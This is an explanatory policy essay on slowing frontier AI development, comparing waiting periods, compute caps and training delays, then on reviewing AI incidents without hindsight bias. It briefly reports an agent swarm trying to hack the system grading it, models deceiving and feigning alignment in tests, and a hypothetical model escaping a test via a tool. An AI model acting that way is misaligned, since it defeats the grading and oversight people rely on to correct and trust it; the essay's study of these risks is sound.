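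Public reasons are more valuable when they come before the change. A country that wants to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state the extraordinary events that justify leaving. North Korea still announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but other governments had warning. SB 53 allows an AI company to give its reasons up to 30 days after changing its framework. A stricter law could require the reasons 30 days before a company weakens its framework. It could also require an outside body to confirm that the rival's model exists and is as dangerous as the company believes, and end the exemption after three months unless that body renewed it. The company would lose some time to its rival while it waited, so the clause would work best if the rival was subject to the same law.

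## Limits that apply without waiting for a trigger

A trigger works only if somebody notices the warning in time. A fixed threshold gives less warning when progress speeds up, and progress may be fastest when AI systems do most of the research and few outsiders can see it. One alternative is to limit the speed of AI development all the time, whether or not anyone has seen a warning. In the autumn of 2026, people in the field debated waiting periods before a company may use a new model in its own research, caps on the computing power used to make models more capable, and delays before large training runs.

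### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The swarm of agents involved had also tried to hack into the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

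METR later found some support for the first reason. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). METR's researchers believed that AI assistance accounted for much of the speedup.

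The September essay proposed embedded evaluators, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, was more specific. It outlined a law that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and allow models to be blocked if they passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The speed limit would apply all the time, while the blocking power would depend on a trigger. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are very large, and that companies can build it safely.

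### Waiting before a model improves its successors

The proposed speed limit would require a company that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. People could use the time to test the model before trusting it with the company's own research.

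How much a waiting period delays AI progress depends on the speed of research as well as the length of the wait. Suppose a company needs eight months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, new models arrive after 8, 12, 14 and 15 months. If the company must wait two months before using each one, research continues at the previous model's speed in the meantime, and the models arrive after 8, 13, 16 and 18 months. Each wait delays the next model by only one month more, but by the fourth model this has doubled the gap between models from one month to two. A waiting period therefore has little effect while research is slow and a much larger effect if research starts to accelerate rapidly.

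Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) says it applies to each model that "advances the frontier". *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) notes that this is much shorter than Amodei recommended, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company may lengthen the period.

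The rule could be hard to enforce. A company might improve a model in many small steps and argue that no single step made it significantly more capable. It might also use the new model for safety research, which Amodei's version allows, and learn things that make the next model stronger. A much longer wait would need less precision about dates. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that companies should do AI research using only models that finished training about nine months earlier. This would also delay the point at which an AI was both capable of sabotaging research and in a position to shape the next model's goals, the paper notes.

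### Capping computing power for research

Companies need computing power to train new models, run experiments and operate the AI systems that help with both. A cap would limit how much of it they could use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, explain how this might work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long.
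2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else.
3. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.
4. The company moves computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work until it is under the cap.

Their sample disclosure shows a company using 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, 19 per cent for customers and 4 per cent for other research. The first three steps would be useful even without a cap, because a company could use them to prove that it had slowed down. The second step is the hardest. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but admit that many cases are borderline.

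Lifland and colleagues proposed a way to avoid some of these arguments. For example, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for research whose code and results it published, with limited exceptions, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors wouldn't need to judge whether the published research was really about safety, since a company has little reason to give its rivals its best methods.

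A cap set as a share of a company's computing power also loosens as the total grows. Reducing the share for capabilities research from 64 to 15 per cent cuts its computing power by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, that research will have as much as it had before the cut after about 13 months, though still well below what it would have had without the cap. A regulator that wanted to hold the pace steady would have to keep lowering the share or set the limit as a fixed amount.

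### Delaying a training run

The simplest limit is to start training later. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work (training models to act as people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

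One reader of Krym's post asked whether anyone could tell this from an ordinary gap in the schedule, since a company that has just finished pretraining models may want its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside Anthropic would probably expose a false claim. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could also check. The company's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, so investors don't seem to have minded, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

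A single company could go further without giving up the race permanently. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops capabilities research, moves that staff to safety and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Being able to resume limits what the company loses if it is the only one to stop. But, as Irving acknowledges, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

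### How much time each limit would buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), published the day after Amodei's second essay, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's estimate for a cap.

| Limit | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to a later milestone | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
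| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months, to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | In force from January 2027, for every improvement to a model |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks, to the same milestone | Kept up as AI research accelerates |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities generally | Not given | Other research continues |
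| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year, to the rapid acceleration of AI progress | Not given | In force from January 2027 |

These are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland calls the conditions for the 60-to-90-day wait generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" hoped for in the September essay.

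Six weeks without pretraining would cause a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime and the eventual training run can use better methods and perhaps more chips. Lifland thinks the model understates this delay, but only slightly.

Estimates of a cap's effect depend on how much research needs experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, a shortage of computing power for experiments is the main limit on progress once AI does most of the other work. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a version of that model to estimate that a company with a tenth of the computing power would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company can still improve its software, which makes its remaining chips more productive. If smaller cuts work in proportion, going from 64 to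 15 per cent would make progress about three times slower at first. The modellers estimated the relation between experiments and progress by polling AI researchers, not by measuring it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizons. But it assumes there will be no software-only takeoff, where AI researchers keep accelerating progress without more chips. If such a takeoff is possible, a cap would give planners much less time than either model implies, in the case where they would need it most.

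### Braking before the cliff

Many people in the AI industry would prefer to slow down only when the evidence calls for it. Under the usual proposal, a company must make a safety case for each model and stop if outside auditors find it unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may work less well than expected.

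Westover asks readers to imagine a magic box that always shows correctly whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. A company that obeyed the box could still be dangerous, because a thief might steal its methods as it got close to building a model too dangerous to release. Other companies and countries would also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now shows that a company is serious because it has to give something up. And if the moment to stop came as a surprise, governments might have too little time to negotiate.

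Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on loose judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and development would probably continue with their approval. Anthropic's biology tests support the first claim, since even a long laboratory trial left the company unsure. The prediction that safety cases won't stop anyone is less certain. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor alignment results, so weak evidence can sometimes stop a release, although the company was judging itself.

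For now Westover would prefer blunt limits, such as a six-month wait before companies use a model for AI research, or a cap on research computing at 10 per cent of its level at the end of 2026. Auditors would have to check dates and chip logs, which is much easier than deciding whether a model might deceive its developers. Westover concedes that a safety-case rule might also stop a company for so long that an adversary overtakes it.

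The disagreement is partly about timing. In August, Lifland and colleagues, who belong to the same group as Westover, called a ceiling on risk the best system if governments could run it well. A company that found a safer but less efficient method could then earn permission to go further, which it could not do under a cap on computing power. They put the risk ceiling last in their sequence because it needs the most preparation and depends on subjective judgements that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse.

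Permanent limits can also lengthen the warning that triggers give. In the earlier example, a trigger set at a quarter of the dangerous level gave eight months' warning. If a cap slows progress to a third of its speed, the same trigger gives 24 months, so a regulator that doubts its tests has a reason to want both a cap and a trigger.

### What slowing down costs

One case against any slowdown rests on the benefits people would lose. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) examines a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considers the interests of people alive today. About 60 million people, or 0.75 per cent of the population, die each year. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend lives, many of them would lose that chance with every year of delay. By this reasoning, a delay is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe faster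 than people are dying, even if the catastrophe was very likely to begin with.

On the extreme assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death, a 126-day delay would lead to about 21 million deaths. For people alive today, the delay would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by at least about 0.26 percentage points. Under the same assumption, someone who puts the total risk of this at 1 per cent could justify a delay of at most about 16 months, even if it removed the risk entirely.

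Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the argument still favours at least a few years of delay under ideal conditions. Early safety research could easily reduce the risk by a percentage point a year. Counting future generations strengthens the case, because the goal is then humanity's survival, and that reduction is compared with the risk from other threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which Carlsmith puts at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. This reasoning assumes that losing control of AI is a realistic danger, and people who consider it far-fetched would see mainly the drawbacks of delay.

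Customers would bear some of those costs directly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, extends the economic model described earlier to ask whether computing power for more safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. If capabilities research slows, customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research is finished. If the chips come from customers, they lose services immediately. Which loss is smaller depends partly on how much a company already spends on research. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, and at that level Gan finds that slowing capabilities research causes the smaller loss. The model represents rivals only by a deadline, so it can't show how they would react.

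The most common objection is that rivals would catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a cap that delayed the American companies by a year might use up the whole lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. This would preserve some of the lead, but nobody has measured how much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips.

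Whether rivals would want to slow down depends on how dangerous they think winning is. In an example of Carlsmith's, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first in a race, 60 per cent if the other country does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the other country races, you have a reason to race too. But if it goes slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, which is hardly worth it to win. Assuming that the other country will race can therefore cause the race. However, a government that doesn't believe in the danger would race whatever the others did.

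Limits can backfire as well. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power over AI or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A limit might also lead to a sudden jump in AI progress later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if governments suddenly lift the limit, or companies evade it, and progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. Under a share cap, a company still has plenty of chips that it could move back to research within days, so a government should raise the cap gradually instead of letting it expire.

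In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) disagrees with these critics. She argues that stopping AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with stopping it too little, and that society is unlikely to forget to restart something so valuable. Her argument is persuasive for a pause that everyone observes. It is weaker against the objection about rivals, because a country can restart its research but may not regain a lead.

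### When delay is worth most

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because companies would have had little to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models provide plenty to study, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

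This is a good argument about research on models, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to train inspectors, improve security at data centres and work out how to verify an agreement. None of that requires a model that can deceive anyone. An early pause might also have made later ones easier to arrange. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice.

People who think the dangerous period is close go further and think AI development may need to slow down or pause. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence perhaps by early 2028 without a slowdown. Jurkovic thinks that in many futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment during the rapid phase, avoiding a catastrophe would require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer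 of training AI from human feedback, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Because no country has a lead that long, this would almost certainly require an international agreement.

If the dangerous period can't be forecast, nobody can time a single pause to coincide with it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing too early stops development when extra effort achieves relatively little, and prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. It recommends brakes that governments can adjust, including a hard cap on total research computing, a rising tax below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs. The cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, and the tax for harms that grow more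 gradually and give society time to adapt.

Gan's model gives a reason to concentrate safety research early, even if the slowdown comes later. What researchers learn at the start protects every later stage, so the advantage of starting early doesn't depend on knowing when the danger will come. In the baseline scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, with more of it early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

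Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also prefers adjustable speed to a halt, because stopping would be a mistake if the country later resumed in a worse position. But Leicht complains that there is no agreement on what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might not follow. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon, perhaps after another serious incident, and to adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. A waiting period is probably the easiest version to prepare, because a company can start with 14 days and a regulator can change the number later. The period would be just as easy to shorten, so the law should specify who may shorten it and on what evidence.

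## Reviewing a surprise without hindsight bias

If governments adopt limits on AI after another serious incident, those limits will depend on what reviewers think went wrong. The review will also affect who loses their job, what next year's budget pays for and which triggers are changed. But reviewers know the outcome, which makes it very hard for them to judge what anyone could have known beforehand.

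### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in experiments with Israeli students. In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated how likely each of four endings was. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one, but only one of these groups was told what had really happened.

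Students who hadn't read an ending gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who had read an ending rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who thought the British had won also found it important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", but those who thought the Gurkhas had won did not.

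In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. They still rated its probability 9.2 points too high. Students asked to guess how other people who didn't know the ending had answered were off by 8.7 points. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

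FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the second experiment and two failures. The successful attempt involved 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they combined all the comparisons. The other failure may describe the same participants, since the two summaries share almost the same sentence. Researchers have found the bias in many other settings, so it is probably real, but its size seems to vary a lot.

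### Judging a precaution after the flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight bias affects judgements about precautions. They showed 76 Stanford students a half-hour slide show, with recorded testimony, about whether the city of Duluth should employ a drawbridge operator through the winter. Ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood, which the operator could prevent by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million in damage. The students therefore had to call the operator necessary if they put the yearly chance of a preventable flood above 10 per cent.

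Some students acted as members of a city committee making the decision. Others acted as jurors after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge warned some of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

| What the students knew | Share who thought the operator was necessary |
|---|---|
| No flood had happened | 24% (6 of 25) |
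| A flood had happened | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| A flood had happened, and the judge warned them about hindsight | 56% (14 of 25) |

The groups were small, and a trial may make people think about blame in a way that a committee meeting does not. But planners face the same change of setting, because they make decisions in meetings and later have to defend them at inquiries.

Most of the committee members made a choice that most of the jurors called negligent. Real planners risk being judged the same way. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff recalls that a 1962 book by Roberta Wohlstetter strongly influenced his work. The book described how people blamed the naval commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signs of the Japanese attack that were very hard to pick out at the time.

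*Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) describes a more recent case. Six days after a group of experts assessed the earthquake risk in the Italian city of L'Aquila, a quake killed 300 people there. In 2012 a court sentenced the group to six years in prison for manslaughter. Prosecutors said the experts had falsely reassured residents, which is a much better reason to blame them than failing to predict an earthquake. Appeal judges later cleared the scientists and shortened a government official's sentence.

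Kamin and Rachlinski expect people who fear being judged in hindsight to spend more on precautions than the risk justifies. Officials may also stop putting their doubts in writing, which would make the next review even less reliable.

Hindsight also leads people to write triggers for the last surprise. After a man tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe in 2001, American airports eventually required passengers to take off their shoes, and they kept the rule until 2025. Later plotters tried liquid explosives and a bomb in a man's underwear. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it responded to a model escaping from a test through one software tool by banning only that tool. Each new rule may be sensible, but a company that adds one after every incident will get many false alarms and may still miss the next problem.

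### A procedure for the review

A review needs records made before the surprise, because memory is unreliable. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found that 399 people misremembered their confidence before a task as closer to how well they had actually done. Training did not reduce this error. For each important decision, planners should therefore record their forecasts, their reasons and the warnings they rejected, including those that came to nothing. If an agency rejected 200 equally convincing warnings and two came true, each deserved about a 1 per cent chance at the time, even if those two seem prophetic later.

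After a surprise, reviewers can use these records to list what people knew on each date. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly estimated the chance of an outcome as events unfolded. They later remembered the pattern of their growing confidence correctly but thought each increase had come earlier than it did. Reviewers should therefore take dates from documents and note who had seen each document. For example, reviewers of a government's decisions in summer 2026 shouldn't assume that officials knew about the faster fall in OpenAI's training loss, which the company revealed only in November.

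Next, reviewers should ask which other outcomes would have looked just as obvious afterwards. AI's success with famous mathematical problems in 2026 now seems a natural result of its rising test scores. If AI had solved none by 2035, people would probably have explained the failure just as easily by the gap Todd suspected between passing tests and having new ideas. The same evidence fits both explanations, so neither would have justified a confident forecast.

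Reviewers should then score the decision separately from its result, which is difficult because people rate the same decision more favourably when it turns out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic experiment on this with 692 people instead of the original 20. In the drawbridge case, if the evidence supported a 5 per cent chance of a flood, the expected damage was $50,000, and the city was right not to pay $100,000 to prevent it, even if a flood came. If the evidence supported a 30 per cent chance, the city was wrong not to pay, even if the river stayed low. Reviewers need a long record, not one flood, to judge whether 5 per cent was a good estimate, so it helps to score many forecasts together, as Todd did.

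Planners should wait until then to change the plan. One surprise can justify some change, as an example from Fischhoff shows. Suppose a judge knows of four wars just like the Gurkha one, and the Gurkhas won two. If the judge then learns of a fifth such war that the Gurkhas won, their share of victories rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If they had won 20 of 40 earlier wars, one more victory would raise it only to 51 per cent. Planners should therefore learn more from a surprise when they knew less beforehand. They should also prefer changes that would have helped with the other outcomes they listed, not just the one that happened.

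According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias grows with time, and judgements may be most accurate within a few hours of the event. An inquiry takes much longer, but witnesses can write their accounts on the first day. Roese and Vohs also report that an animated reconstruction of a road accident more than doubled the bias compared with text and diagrams, so an animated replay of an AI incident could easily mislead. People will keep honest records only if the records don't automatically become evidence against them. American pilots, for instance, can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation by reporting it within ten days to a scheme run by NASA.

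### How well these steps work

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might help.

Considering other outcomes has better evidence behind it. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their instruction failed partly because it encouraged students to imagine other outcomes but didn't make them state reasons. A review should probably require people to write down why each outcome might have happened.

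Two or three alternatives are enough, according to Roese and Vohs. People who struggle to think of more may conclude that no other outcome was plausible. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported this effect in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). People who knew who had won the Gurkha war gave that result a 58 per cent chance. The figure was 54 per cent for people who had to list two ways the other side could have won, and 68 per cent for those who had to list ten. These numbers deserve caution because journals retracted eight of Sanna's papers after questions about his work, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*. The 2002 paper does not seem to be one of them.

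*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that considering alternatives may also work because people just split the difference between two answers or move towards the middle of the scale. This would help a reviewer who now thinks a surprise was 95 per cent likely. But if an event looked 5 per cent likely beforehand and a reviewer now says 30 per cent, moving towards 50 makes the error worse.

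The evidence on reconstructing an earlier view is mixed. Fischhoff's students mostly failed when he asked them to ignore the ending. But *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found that people's estimates fell again when they were told to judge in foresight after being told to judge in hindsight. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a 2026 study of a related bias, 293 people judged an innocent suspect. Brief instructions to look for evidence against their own beliefs made them no more accurate. The researchers think a sustained, structured process is more likely to work.

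Appointing experts as reviewers doesn't reliably prevent hindsight bias either. Roese and Vohs cite a large 2004 analysis that found no relation between expertise and hindsight bias. They think expertise helps mainly where people get clear and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. AI policymakers rarely get such feedback.

The most promising remedy may be to use some reviewers who don't know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether someone was negligent before they learn what happened. They think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but that it would be enormously difficult in practice. It wouldn't work for a famous disaster, because reviewers would already know the outcome. After a near miss inside an AI company, though, the company could give outsiders the file as it stood on the day of the decision, mixed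 with files on similar decisions that ended well. If 24 per cent of these reviewers would have taken a precaution and 58 per cent of informed reviewers say the same, the difference is a rough measure of the company's hindsight bias.

### Thresholds that move when a model reaches them

People can also make the opposite error, deciding that a threshold was never very alarming once a model has passed it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether people could tell a machine from a human in a typed conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it played a suitable character. Governments hardly reacted. This was arguably reasonable, because by then it was clear that a model could chat convincingly and still fail at long tasks. But if people find a good explanation every time, no result will lead them to act.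 A company that raises a threshold by a quarter five times roughly triples it, though each change looks modest.

A reviewer can make both errors at once. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards than they had before, yet their memories of what they had expected moved towards the outcome. An official might therefore sincerely say that nobody could have seen an event coming, but also remember being more worried about it than they were at the time.

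A 2025 proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments" is meant to resist this drift. People would work out what they would have promised a few years earlier, then act as though they had promised it. In 2020, for example, someone might have promised to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deception or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done so in tests. Under the proposal, companies should now pause at least until AI safety researchers agree on safeguards and companies put them in place. They should also pause if a model has only nearly met a condition, because possible danger is reason enough.

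This approach is appealing because people in 2020 had no current product to protect. But nobody made these promises, and working out what people would have promised without knowing the outcome is the same task that Fischhoff's students did badly. Someone compiling the list today may unconsciously choose conditions that models have already met. Documents written at the time would be a safer basis.

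Later knowledge can also be a good reason to change a threshold. In 2020 it would have been sensible to assume that a model able to deceive its developers could also do great damage. Some of the models that later did this in tests gave themselves away in their written reasoning and could not have done much harm. Deception may still deserve a strong response, but perhaps not the one that people would have chosen in 2020. Unfortunately, somebody looking for an excuse would say the same thing. These questions help to tell learning from excuse:

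- Did anyone write down, before a model reached the threshold, why that level seemed dangerous?
- Does the new evidence show that this reason was wrong?
- Would the same people have accepted the evidence before they had a product to delay?
- Have they set a new threshold and response before testing the next model?

Suppose a company set a threshold of 70 on a biology test because it expected a model with that score to help novices complete a difficult but harmless laboratory task. Its next model scores 75. If a large trial then shows that novices do no better at the task with the model than without it, the company has new evidence and can reasonably replace the test. If the company only says that the questions were easier than they looked, that is probably an excuse, because it could have checked them when it set the threshold. A company may also say that its rivals won't wait, as Anthropic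 did when it dropped its commitment to pause. That can be a reason to change the planned response, but it isn't evidence that the model is less dangerous.

Outsiders can also look at the direction of a company's past changes to its thresholds. If the thresholds were honest best estimates, new evidence should sometimes lead the company to tighten one. If tightening and relaxing were equally likely, a company that changed six thresholds would have a 1 in 64 chance of relaxing all six. A company might deliberately set its thresholds low and expect to relax most of them, but it should say so beforehand and state what evidence would justify relaxing them. It should also review the thresholds that its models have not reached, because reviewers who look only at the ones delaying a product will mostly find reasons to raise them.
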